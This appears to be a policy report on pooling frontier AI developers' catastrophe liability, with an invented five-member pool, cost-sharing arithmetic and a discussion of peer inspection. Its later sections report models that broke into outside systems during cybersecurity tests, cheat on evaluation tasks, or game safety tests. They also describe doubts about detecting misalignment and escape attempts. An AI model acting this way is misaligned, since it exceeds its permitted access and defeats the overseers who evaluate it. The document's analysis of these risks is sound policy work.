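This arrangement is close to what shipowners do, except that the government replaces the commercial reinsurers. Shared claims would be frequent enough for the pool to learn which members were riskier. However, taxpayers would pay for catastrophes. A developer would share the cost of its rivals' routine failures but much less of the cost of a disaster, even though its interest in their safety matters most for preventing disasters.

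Stetler proposes eligibility conditions for the scheme that could change with the technology. These could work well if someone competent set and enforced them. But a developer that needs insurance to operate, and must meet conditions to get it, is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* also argues for pooling routine losses. It describes group captives and similar pools as the next plausible private arrangement for sectors whose members use AI in similar ways, because members can share ordinary claims and buy reinsurance for larger ones.

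*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) applies this idea to companies that sell or use AI, using the shipowners' clubs as a model. It proposes starting with separate pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Membership would be compulsory above a certain scale, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Victims would not have to prove fault, but the pool could recover money from a member whose negligence caused the harm.

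Her plan would have many members and frequent claims, as the shipowners' clubs do. It is better suited to covering harm from a biased hiring system or a faulty diagnosis than from an attack with a biological weapon, which would fall outside all three sectors.

### Who joins, what triggers payment and who inspects

The Lawfare article by Trout, Kvist and Dattani has no row of its own because it develops the mutual in the first row.

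| Proposal | Who must take part | What triggers payment | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | Developers at the very frontier must insure, through a mutual, an association or another qualifying insurer | Liability for a catastrophe named in the law | The insurer, perhaps with engineers on loan from developers |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | The report recommends a mutual but does not settle whether joining would be compulsory | Members' losses for the mutual, a defined event for the bonds, and losses above the private layers for the government | The mutual, perhaps with the results of government tests |
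| Friedman's shared liability | All frontier developers, by law | Damages above what the responsible developer can pay, or another threshold | No designated body; developers watch one another and may agree to outside audits |
| Stetler's three tiers | Frontier developers must buy private insurance | Recurring losses for the pool and extreme ones for federal reinsurance | Oversight comes through the conditions of eligibility |

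Friedman's and Trout's plans could work together. The liability Friedman proposes could apply to losses above a developer's insurance coverage, whoever the insurer was. If the insurer were Trout's mutual, it would pay first and provide the inspectors that Friedman's plan lacks. Stetler's and Trout's plans conflict more directly, because Stetler would have taxpayers cover the largest losses, while Trout wants developers to have more of their own money at stake.

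### Steps by developers and lawmakers

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that developers, insurers or lawmakers have started to form a frontier AI risk pool, although private talks or a little-noticed bill could exist.

The closest step toward a mutual or shared liability is a plan for common standards. In October 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading AI companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could do some of what a mutual does, but setting standards would not by itself give victims a fund to claim on or make one developer pay for another's accident.

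AI companies' suppliers seem to be moving towards insuring themselves against physical risks. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes the spread of captives for AI data centres. Captives make sense for buildings, but a developer used to having its own may be less willing to join a shared insurer later.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that a federal backstop is politically unlikely for now because no large correlated AI loss has yet forced the government and insurers to act. Congress passed the terrorism backstop a year after September 11, and the power companies founded their inspection body nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

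## A worked example: a pool of five AI developers

The pool in this section is invented, because no frontier AI pool exists yet. Five developers each buy $2 billion of liability cover, the smallest limit Trout would accept in a compulsory scheme. Each pays 6% of that limit a year, the bottom of the range he heard from insurers for smaller policies. Before anyone can work out who pays for a disaster, the five have to agree on the pool's legal form, who can join, what it covers, each member's share, when it can call on members for more money, and the terms for leaving.

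### Legal form

An American pool could be a risk retention group, a liability insurer owned by the companies it covers, all of which must be in similar businesses. Congress created these groups for product liability in 1981 and opened them to most other commercial liability in 1986, after insurance prices rose a second time, according to *Risk Retention Groups*, an overview on the insurance site Captive.com.

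Under the *Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986*, a group needs a licence from only one state. It gives that state's regulator a plan or feasibility study covering its limits, deductibles and rates, and can then insure its members anywhere in the country. Most insurance laws of the other states don't apply to it. Several of the Act's terms would matter to AI developers:

- The group can sell only liability insurance. It could pay people harmed by a model, but not for a developer's burnt data centre.
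- It can't exclude a company solely to give its members a competitive advantage. The five could probably reject an applicant that failed a published safety standard, but a start-up they turned away without a good reason would have grounds to complain.
- No state guaranty fund pays claims if the group fails, and every policy must carry a notice that explains this.
- A state that requires proof of financial responsibility for a licence can decide whether a risk retention group's policy counts. If a state licensed frontier developers, its rules could therefore make the pool essential or useless.

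The alternative is a group captive in Bermuda, where the nuclear industry's first mutual opened and where OIL is still based. The law firm Kennedys (2021) counted more than 1,200 insurers and reinsurers registered there and described Bermuda as the largest supplier of catastrophe reinsurance to US insurers. A Bermuda company could cover property as well as liability, but it could not use the 1986 Act, which admits Bermuda insurers only if they were operating before 1985. It would therefore need another lawful way to insure members in each state.

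Some developers' parent companies, such as Google and Microsoft, already own captives. OIL would insure a member's captive instead of the member itself, but Marsh notes that the parent had to provide a guarantee if the captive was the shareholder. An AI pool of either kind should require the same guarantee, because a subsidiary with few assets could not pay calls of $1 billion on its own.

For American developers that want only liability cover, a risk retention group looks simpler, and the example assumes one.

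### Who may join

NEIL's members must have a stake in a reactor, OIL's must be large and creditworthy, and the Price-Anderson Act requires the operator of every large reactor to take part. The AI pool would need a technical test for membership, such as having trained a model above a set level of capability, and a credit test like OIL's. The credit test would be harder to agree on, because some frontier developers depend on investors' money while others belong to very profitable companies.

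OIL also tied a member's limit to its size. In 2013 a member could buy cover worth at most 10% of its gross assets, unless it agreed to pay as if it had $3 billion in assets. Under the 10% rule, an AI developer would need $20 billion in assets to buy $2 billion of cover. Trout suggests that, if the law required insurance, the required amount could rise with a developer's activity so that smaller companies could afford it.

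### What the pool covers

The AI pool would cover harm to others, as shipowners' clubs and law firms' mutuals do, whereas NEIL and OIL mostly cover damage to members' own property. It would pay only for catastrophes listed in the policy, such as an attack on infrastructure or a weapon built with a model's help, and would exclude copyright claims.

The policy also has to define what counts as a single event. Suppose criminals use one flaw in a model to break into 1,000 companies over six months. If each break-in is a separate event with its own $2 billion limit, the pool has promised far more than it could pay. OIL's definition for Atlantic storms is a useful precedent. It counts all losses from one named storm as one event, however long the storm lasts and wherever it goes, including damage from shutting down a plant before the storm arrives. An AI policy could similarly treat all harm from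 one flaw as one event. It would have to specify whether that includes claims from customers whose businesses stopped because the developer withdrew the model.

Ordinary insurers may unintentionally increase the pool's claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises them to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from the failure of an AI model that a customer's products depend on. Customers without that cover would have more reason to sue the developer.

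### How members share the cost

American reactor operators owe an equal amount for each large reactor, ALAS charges law firms per lawyer, and OIL uses assets weighted by type of business. NEIL can also charge more after a bad inspection. An AI pool could measure exposure in several ways, all with drawbacks:

- Revenue is easy to audit, but a model that anyone can download for free may earn almost nothing and still do great harm.
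- Computing power is a rough guide to how capable a developer's models are. But a developer that runs long safety tests also uses more of it, and one that finds a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would pay less.
- Audited risk would give developers the best reason to be careful, if an auditor could tell which of them was safer.

As a compromise, the pool could adapt OIL's formula by multiplying each developer's revenue by a weight for the kind of product. With a weight of 2 for autonomous agents and 1 for everything else, a developer that earned $10 billion from each would have a weighted revenue of $30 billion. OIL also fixes each member's share at the time of the loss. Under the same rule, a developer couldn't reduce its bill for a disaster by selling a division afterwards. The example starts with equal shares to keep the arithmetic simple.

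### Calls

NEIL can call up to ten annual premiums, while OIL spreads each loss over five years. The AI pool uses NEIL's multiple, which raises far more relative to the limit because the pool's premium is so high. In NEIL's 2008 policy for the South Texas Project, the premium was $1,752,500 for $500 million of cover, so ten premiums came to 3.5% of the limit. In the AI pool, ten premiums come to $1.2 billion, or 60% of the limit. NEIL would have needed the maximum call on 29 such policies to fund one full loss, while the AI pool would need it from two members.

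The high multiple is also a reason to hesitate before joining. A developer would get $2 billion of cover but would promise up to $1.2 billion, on top of its premium, for accidents at four companies it doesn't control.

### Exit

A member that leaves NEIL can still receive calls for past policy years, a member that leaves OIL must pay its remaining instalments at once, and a departing shipowner can pay a release call to end its liability for further calls. An AI pool would need at least NEIL's rule, and probably a long notice period, because it would have so few members. The 13 companies that left OIL after the 2005 hurricanes together accounted for only 9.5% of its gross assets, The Royal Gazette reported. If one of the five developers left, the pool would lose 20% of its premiums and each remaining member's share of a loss would rise from 20% to 25%.

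Someone might also misuse a model years after its developer has left the pool, particularly if users have their own copies. Former members of OIL could report claims for five years, but could recover no more than the share of OIL's assets they would have received if it had closed. An AI pool would have to decide whether its cover depends on when the model was released, when the harm occurred or when the claim was made.

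| Choice | NEIL | OIL (2013 rules) | Shipowners' clubs | Invented AI pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Mutual with origins in Bermuda, run from Delaware | Bermuda mutual | 12 non-profit mutuals that share large claims | US risk retention group |
| Who may join | Companies with a stake in a reactor | Energy companies with $1 billion of assets and good credit or security | Shipowners whose ships and records a club accepts | Frontier developers that pass a credit test |
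| What it covers | Members' plants and lost output | Members' property and sudden pollution | Harm to others | Harm to others from listed catastrophes |
| Shares | Premiums, which can rise after inspections | Assets weighted by sector | Type of ship, size and claims record | Equal at first, then weighted revenue |
| Calls | Up to 10 annual premiums | Five yearly instalments after each loss | Extra calls until the policy year closes | Up to 10 annual premiums |
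| Exit | Calls for past years continue | All remaining instalments due at once | Release call, bank guarantee or continued liability | Long notice, and calls for past years continue |

### One, two and three failures

The figures here are invented and leave out expenses, interest and retentions. Each developer pays a $120 million premium, so the pool holds $600 million after a year. Then one member's model causes a disaster that uses up that member's full $2 billion limit, and the pool has to collect another $1.4 billion from its members. Each of the five owes $280 million, but if the member whose model caused the disaster can't pay, the other four owe $350 million each.

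If two developers failed at once, the other three would have to cover $3.4 billion. Each would owe about $1.13 billion, just within the $1.2 billion cap on its calls. If three failed, the pool would need $5.4 billion, but the remaining two would owe at most $2.4 billion.

| Members that fail and can't pay calls | Claims | Needed from calls | Bill for each survivor | Share of claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
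| 1 | $2 billion | $1.4 billion | $350 million | 100% |
| 2 | $4 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.13 billion | 100% |
| 3 | $6 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.2 billion (maximum) | 50% |
| 4 | $8 billion | $7.4 billion | $1.2 billion (maximum) | About 23% |
| 5 | $10 billion | $9.4 billion | No survivors | 6% |

A higher price would help only a little. At 10%, the pool would start with $1 billion and could call $2 billion from each member, but it would still be $1 billion short after three failures.

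Whether the failed developers can pay matters much more. If all three could still pay their calls, each of the five members would owe $1.08 billion of the $5.4 billion, which is below the maximum, and every claim would be paid in full. A property insurer could deduct a failed member's call from its claim, but a liability pool can't do that fairly, because the money is for the people the member harmed.

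The pool would be weakest at the start, because its own funds would not reach $2 billion until the fourth year's premiums came in. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of a full loss each year, the chance of at least one full loss in the first three years would be about 26%. The founders could put in their own capital to avoid relying on calls so early.

### The same loss under OIL's method

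OIL's members repay a loss over five years. With equal shares, each of the five developers would owe $400 million for a $2 billion loss, or $80 million a year. That is less than the $120 million premium in the first version, and the developers would pay nothing in years when they had no past loss to repay.

But the victims can't wait five years for their money. OIL could pay at once because it already had billions of dollars in surplus. A new AI pool that collected nothing in advance would have to borrow the whole $2 billion, and at 8% interest each member's annual instalment would rise from $80 million to about $100 million. The lender would also have to trust the members to pay for five years, including the one that had just caused a disaster. If that member dropped out immediately, the other four would owe about $125 million a year each.

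The method is attractive for moderate losses that a pool can pay from its own funds while it waits. To pay for a first catastrophe, the pool would have to borrow.

### When one flaw affects every developer

If failures were independent and each developer had a 2% chance of failing in any given year, two or more would fail in the same year about once in 260 years, and three or more about once in 13,000 years.

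Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that one flaw causes a full loss at all five developers, and that each developer's separate risk falls to 1.5%. Each still has about a 2% chance of a loss, and the pool's average losses are still about $200 million a year. But three or more developers now fail together about once in 200 years, 65 times as often as before. A pool that set premiums from average losses alone would charge the same in both cases.

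The shared flaw also increases how much money a cautious insurer would want available. One common benchmark, which Trout describes, is the loss that an insurer has only a 1-in-250 chance of exceeding in a year. That loss is $2 billion if the five developers are independent and $10 billion if they share the flaw.

Nobody knows how likely a shared flaw is, but there are reasons to take the risk seriously. Developers train similar models with similar methods and share some software and suppliers, so a technique for defeating one company's safeguards may work on another's. The market is also concentrated, with more than 80% of deployments depending on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The pool could therefore be in trouble even if a flaw didn't affect its two smallest members.

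NEIL and Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) limit this danger by capping what they pay for one event. When OIL advertised more than $19 billion of total limits, its cap for a single event was $1.2 billion. If the AI pool copied NEIL's stricter rule, it would pay no more than one full limit for a shared flaw. After three failures it would owe $2 billion instead of $6 billion, and the two remaining members would pay $700 million each. But the victims of each failed developer would receive about $667 million, instead of the $1 billion they would get if the pool paid out everything it could collect. The cap keeps the pool solvent by leaving more of the loss with the victims, which is harder to defend in a liability pool than in one where members insure their own buildings.

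### Whether the members could pay

The 2005 hurricanes raised energy prices, which helped most of OIL's members pay for the losses. An AI disaster would probably make it harder for developers to pay. Customers might stop using similar models, governments might suspend them, and investors might refuse to put in more money, all in the same weeks that the calls fell due. A surviving developer could therefore owe $1.13 billion and have little income.

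*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) notes that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the US Federal Reserve have described the AI boom as a risk to economic growth. Even an insurer with no AI customers could lose money on its investments in a crash. The pool should therefore keep its funds in safe assets such as short-term government bonds. In 2002 NEIL had about half its investments in shares, which would be a poor choice for a pool that may need the money just after AI shares collapse.

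A pool can also decide who bears the loss if members default. The master policy for American reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, leaves most of that risk with the victims and the government rather than the insurers.

Collateral would be better for victims. Suppose each developer had to provide a bank's letter of credit for its maximum call, as NEIL can require from a member. The banks would then pay the calls of any developers that failed. If three failed, the pool could collect the full $5.4 billion and pay every claim. If banks charged 3% a year, each letter would cost $36 million, on top of the $120 million premium. Strong companies might pay less, while a developer with weak finances might not find a bank willing to provide a letter, which would give the other members reason to doubt its promise to pay.

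If shares are unequal, the pool might also depend heavily on its largest members. Suppose the shares are 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with the same $600 million in total premiums and a $2 billion limit for each developer. If the two smallest developers fail, the other three can easily pay the claims. If the two largest fail, the others can supply at most $2.1 billion of the $3.4 billion needed after premiums, so the pool pays only about two-thirds of the claims. The largest developers probably have the most users, so they may also be the most likely to cause a large loss. OIL required collateral in advance from any member with more than 30% of a pool. Here that rule would apply to the largest developer but not the second-largest.

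### Reinsurance

Shipowners' clubs offer cover far beyond their own means because reinsurers pay most of the largest claims. Even Gard's free reserves, which The Royal Gazette reported as the highest of any club in 2024-25 at $1.57 billion, would not cover one full loss in the AI pool.

Reinsurers are unlikely to do as much for AI developers. Trout doubts that much more than $500 million of cover would be available. Suppose the pool bought $500 million of reinsurance at 8%, or $40 million a year. After one failure, each of the four survivors would owe $235 million instead of $350 million. After three failures, the pool could pay 58% of claims instead of 50%. Reinsurance on this scale would mostly help with the loss that members could already afford.

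A reinsurer that agreed to cover an accident at one AI developer might still limit or exclude claims from a flaw shared by all five, which is the risk the pool most needs help with. Reinsurers already restrict the shipping clubs' cover in similar ways. Their annual limits on the clubs' cyberattack and pandemic claims date from 2022, according to the International Group. They also still exclude some waters affected by the war in Ukraine from the clubs' excess war cover, and West P&I reports that the clubs buy back only $125 million of cover for those excluded risks.

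Letters of credit would help more if three developers failed, adding $3 billion for $180 million a year at the invented price. They cost less per dollar added because a surviving developer has to repay the bank, whereas a reinsurer bears the loss itself. This also means they don't reduce what the survivors owe.

### A state backstop

A government can pay when several developers and their investors are in trouble at the same time, because most of its income comes from outside the AI industry. It could also lend the pool money while members paid their calls over several years, which would make OIL's method practical for a new pool.

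The American terrorism programme is one model. Insurers first pay a deductible based on their premiums, and above a threshold the federal government pays most of the remaining losses. According to AI Frontiers, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance if total insured losses stay below legal limits.

The government would find it harder to recover its money from so small an industry. After three failures, it would have to fill a gap of $3 billion. If it recovered the money from the two surviving developers over ten years, each would owe $150 million a year, more than its original premium of $120 million. A surcharge on everyone who buys AI services would spread the cost more widely, but customers would be paying for accidents they could do little to prevent.

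According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the Price-Anderson system has earned the US government modest net revenue. This is weak evidence that a backstop for AI would be cheap, because no American reactor accident has yet used up the industry's own money.

A very large disaster would leave the government with almost the whole bill. The terrorism programme modelled one attack on nuclear power plants that cost more than $240 billion, 24 times the five developers' combined limits. Trout and his co-authors think an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. If one developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay $20 billion itself, the pool would add $2 billion, and the remaining $78 billion would fall on taxpayers or the victims.

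## Would rival AI developers monitor each other, and would it make AI safer?

The hypothetical pool would pay only 2% of a $100 billion disaster, so it would be worth having mainly if it made disasters rarer. Whether it would do so depends on what a developer gains by being careful and whether its rivals could tell if it were careless.

### When a developer pays for safety

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts its chance of causing a $2 billion loss that year from 5% to 1%. Its expected loss falls from $100 million to $20 million, so the precaution saves $80 million on average. Whether anyone buys it depends on who would bear the loss:

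| Who decides | Most it could lose | Expected saving | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured developer that can pay in full | $2 billion | $80 million | Yes |
| Uninsured developer that can pay only $1 billion | $1 billion | $40 million | No |
| Member of a pool of five, with equal shares and one price for all | $400 million | $16 million | No |
| The pool as a whole | $2 billion | $80 million | Yes, if checking costs less than $30 million |

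The member refuses because it would pay the whole $50 million while the other four received $64 million of the benefit. If all five took the precaution, each would spend $50 million and save $80 million, but each would do better still by skipping it while the others paid. The pool can solve this by making the precaution a condition of cover. Each member would then gain $30 million a year, minus the cost of inspections.

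Members would be unlikely to inspect each other separately. If it cost $20 million to inspect one rival, a member paying alone would gain at most $16 million from the rival's better behaviour. If all five members split the cost, each would pay $4 million. Peer monitoring therefore needs a jointly funded body, like the one the nuclear industry set up.

Monitoring also needs penalties large enough to deter cheating. A member that secretly skips the precaution saves $50 million and bears $16 million of extra expected losses, for an expected net gain of $34 million. If inspectors catch half of such cases, the penalty has to exceed $68 million, which is more than half of the invented pool's annual premium of $120 million. A 20% surcharge on that premium would be $24 million, too little even if inspectors caught every case. Suspending the member's cover would be a stronger threat if the member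 needed it.

The pool has no financial interest in preventing harm above its coverage limit. If the disaster would do $20 billion of harm, the precaution is worth $800 million a year to the public but still only $80 million to the pool. The pool would have no financial reason to require the precaution if it cost $100 million, although the public would gain eight times that amount.

Checking that precautions work will probably be harder than paying for inspectors. Five developers could spend up to $150 million a year on inspections before the cost cancelled out the gain. That is more than the whole budget of INPO, which inspects every American nuclear plant. But inspectors might not be able to confirm that a precaution was working, and perhaps no one could know that it had cut the risk from 5% to 1%.

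### What outside evaluators could check

The nearest thing AI developers have to a shared inspector is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so direct rivals can accept the same outside inspector, at least for a short pilot.

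METR has since published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields. So outsiders can catch mistakes in a developer's reasoning and add evidence of their own.

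The October review was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions where the stakes were high. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

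This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Still, the result is a problem for an insurer, because a premium should fall when a developer adopts good safeguards, and the reviewers could not establish that the safeguards kept the risk low. If the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, it could rise with the next model even if the developer remained just as careful.

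Inspectors and developers can still disagree when inspectors have more access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers had a private version of the report and much other internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If an insurance policy required extra safeguards once a model crossed such a threshold, the developer and the inspector could disagree about whether the requirement applied yet.

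Preparing for an inspection can also reveal problems before the inspector has found anything. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts but missed some that it should have included. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

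One outside partner had built all four tests. Other developers who used the same partner could repeat the mistake, and a pool that circulated incident reports could warn them. An inspector can also check precautions such as a rule that certain tests must run on machines with no internet connection, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

Most claims about AI safety are harder to check than that. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". Developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model can also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass that test.

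Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself disclosed), and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts in its favour, but Gyges is right about METR's authority. An insurance contract could partly solve this problem, because a member that cancelled the pool's right to inspect would lose its cover.

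### Comparing one developer with another

Testing finished models is easier, since outsiders can do it without seeing how a developer works. Suppose a tester gives several developers' models the same tasks and finds that one developer's only model cheats in 1% of runs, while a rival's two models cheat in 8% and 60%.

Such differences would suggest that a flat price was unfair. But a single grade for the rival would hide the gap between its two models, so a pool would do better to rate each model and weight its rating by how much customers use it. The pool would still have to guess how cheating relates to catastrophes, because nobody knows whether a model that cheats ten times as often is ten times as likely to cause a $2 billion loss. Developers could also respond to a price based on these tasks by training their models to behave well on them.

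A pool that charged developers by how capable their models were would face a similar problem. If it measured capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, a developer could avoid higher charges by improving its models in ways perplexity didn't detect. For example, it could use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

### Trade secrets and security

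Rivals might accept a common inspector but still refuse to let it tell the others what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

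This arrangement could work for routine inspections, because members need to know whether a rival meets the pool's conditions but don't need the details of how it trains its models. It would be harder to maintain after a disaster. A developer that owed $350 million for a competitor's accident would want proof that the competitor had kept to its policy, and some of that proof might be in documents the developer wasn't allowed to see. NEIL can refer a dispute to a panel of other members' employees, but an AI pool would need arbitrators from outside the industry.

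Security is a separate problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. An inspector with access to five developers would be an attractive target for spies, who could obtain information about all five by infiltrating one organisation.

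Anthropic's solution, announced in October 2026, is to give a team of inspectors from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees use the company's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A pool could place a separate team at each developer and allow the teams to report only their conclusions. But then no inspector would see all five companies, so a flaw they shared would be harder to spot, and a shared flaw is the danger most likely to exhaust the pool's money.

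The developers also couldn't easily borrow inspectors from each other as nuclear plants do. An engineer who spent two weeks studying a competitor's training methods would take that knowledge back to their own company. Former employees and specialist nonprofits would be more practical inspectors, if there are enough of them. Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, which would rule out many former staff unless they sold their shares.

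### Racing and free-riding

Some precautions cost far more than $50 million because they take time. Suppose a developer could save the pool the same $80 million by testing a model for another month. If it waited alone, it might lose $300 million as customers moved to a rival. If all five waited, customers would have no better model to switch to, and each developer might lose only $60 million. A pool could therefore gain by requiring everyone to wait, even though no member would choose to wait alone.

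The best argument for pooling among competitors is that they could monitor each other. Friedman, who wants developers to share liability for catastrophes, describes their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cuts corners because it can't trust the others to be careful. He quotes Elon Musk, who said that he had held back on robotics, then decided that it would happen with or without him and went "pedal to the metal". A rule that binds every serious competitor removes that excuse, but if it leaves out one strong developer, perhaps in another country, it mostly helps that developer.

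Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 gives reason to doubt that developers would accept such a rule voluntarily. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's call could still have been sincere, since a company may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone.

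Anthropic's written policies follow the same reasoning. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued that a careful company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic's approach lets it lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without one. If each developer can point to a less careful rival, the least careful one can end up setting the standard. A pool could counter this by enforcing a minimum that members can't waive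 even if another developer breaks it.

Free-riding would remain a problem even if developers weren't racing each other. Mengesha points out that preparing for AI failures benefits many people, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. Suppose a $60 million research project would cut every developer's chance of a $2 billion loss by one percentage point. It would save each developer $20 million on average, so none would pay for it alone, but a pool of five would save $100 million and should fund it. A sixth developer outside the pool could read the results and save $20 million without contributing. Compulsory membership would prevent this, and customers could too if enough of them refused to buy from developers without the pool's cover.

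Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a climate disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, they contribute too little, even if they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers disagree about where the danger begins, so they may each wait for clearer evidence.

Mengesha suggests that developers, cloud companies and governments file plans in advance for responding to particular emergencies. They could also put up bonds or insurance that they would forfeit if they failed to act. A pool could make such a plan a condition of cover. The developers would only have to agree on what each would do if it saw certain signs, even if they disagreed about how likely a disaster was. An inspector could later check whether each developer had followed its plan.

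### The sceptics' case

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers generally make good regulators. Their 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* is the main critique of the idea. In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, applied similar doubts to AI. Trout, who wants developers to form a mutual, summarises the critics' evidence fairly. The critics have found insurers that failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with each other, charged too little in order to win customers, and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

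The first problem is that insurance weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose the precaution from the opening example cost $30 million instead of $50 million. The uninsured developer with only $1 billion would buy it, because it would save the developer $40 million. If that developer joined the flat-priced pool, the precaution would save it only $16 million, so it would stop buying it and become more dangerous. Inspections improve safety overall only if they more than offset this effect, and Trout defines an insurer's "net regulatory effect" as what is left after subtracting it.

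The second problem is that an insurer may benefit little from preventing losses. If it pays for safety research, its customers can take the results to a cheaper insurer at the next renewal. It can also profit from a dangerous industry by charging high premiums, without making the industry safer. And if insurers compete on price before anyone understands the risk, a developer can mistake a low premium for evidence that it has little to worry about.

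The third problem is that an insurer wants to reduce claims, which isn't the same as reducing harm. Suppose victims must prove negligence and would win 60% of the time. The original $50 million precaution then saves the pool only 60% of $80 million, or $48 million, so it is no longer worth requiring. But the pool could spend $5 million on legal advice and better paperwork that cut the victims' chance of winning to 30%. With a 5% chance of a $2 billion loss, that would reduce expected claims by $30 million without preventing any injuries.

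Negligence law would also give the pool a reason to keep safety standards low, as Trout warns. In this example, the strict liability he favours would remove both problems. The precaution would again be worth $80 million, and paperwork documenting the developer's care would be worth little.

The comparison with cyber insurance is probably the hardest part of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument to answer. Cyber insurers have thousands of customers and frequent claims, yet they have struggled to tell which companies are secure. A frontier AI insurer would have a handful of customers, whose products change every few months, and no record of catastrophes. METR had difficulty verifying the effect of Anthropic's safeguards even with much better access than a cyber insurer usually gets, which supports their view.

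A mutual avoids some of these problems. If one insurer covers every frontier developer, no other insurer can undercut it, and its members keep the savings from shared research. Trout also argues that insurers can add the most where other pressures are weakest. A company loses business when its product injures its customers, but someone attacked with a weapon that a model helped design was probably never a customer, so the developer loses much less business.

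He adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Suppose a developer in the opening example believes that its risk is 2% and that the precaution would cut it to 0.4%, when the real figures are 5% and 1%. It expects the precaution to save only $32 million, so it refuses to spend $50 million on it, even if it is uninsured and could pay every claim. An insurer with a more realistic view could overrule it. If the pool's engineers all came from the same few companies, though, they might share the founders' optimism.

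The sceptics are probably right that a pool could not price developers' catastrophic risk accurately. Their case is weaker against requiring specific practices as a condition of cover, such as isolating dangerous tests from the internet, reporting incidents quickly and letting outsiders examine the logs. If a pool made AI safer, it would most likely do so through rules like these, and the improvement would depend on whether the rules addressed the ways disasters actually happen.

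### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree on safety rules have to consider the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Businesses and customers harmed by an illegal agreement can generally sue for three times their losses.

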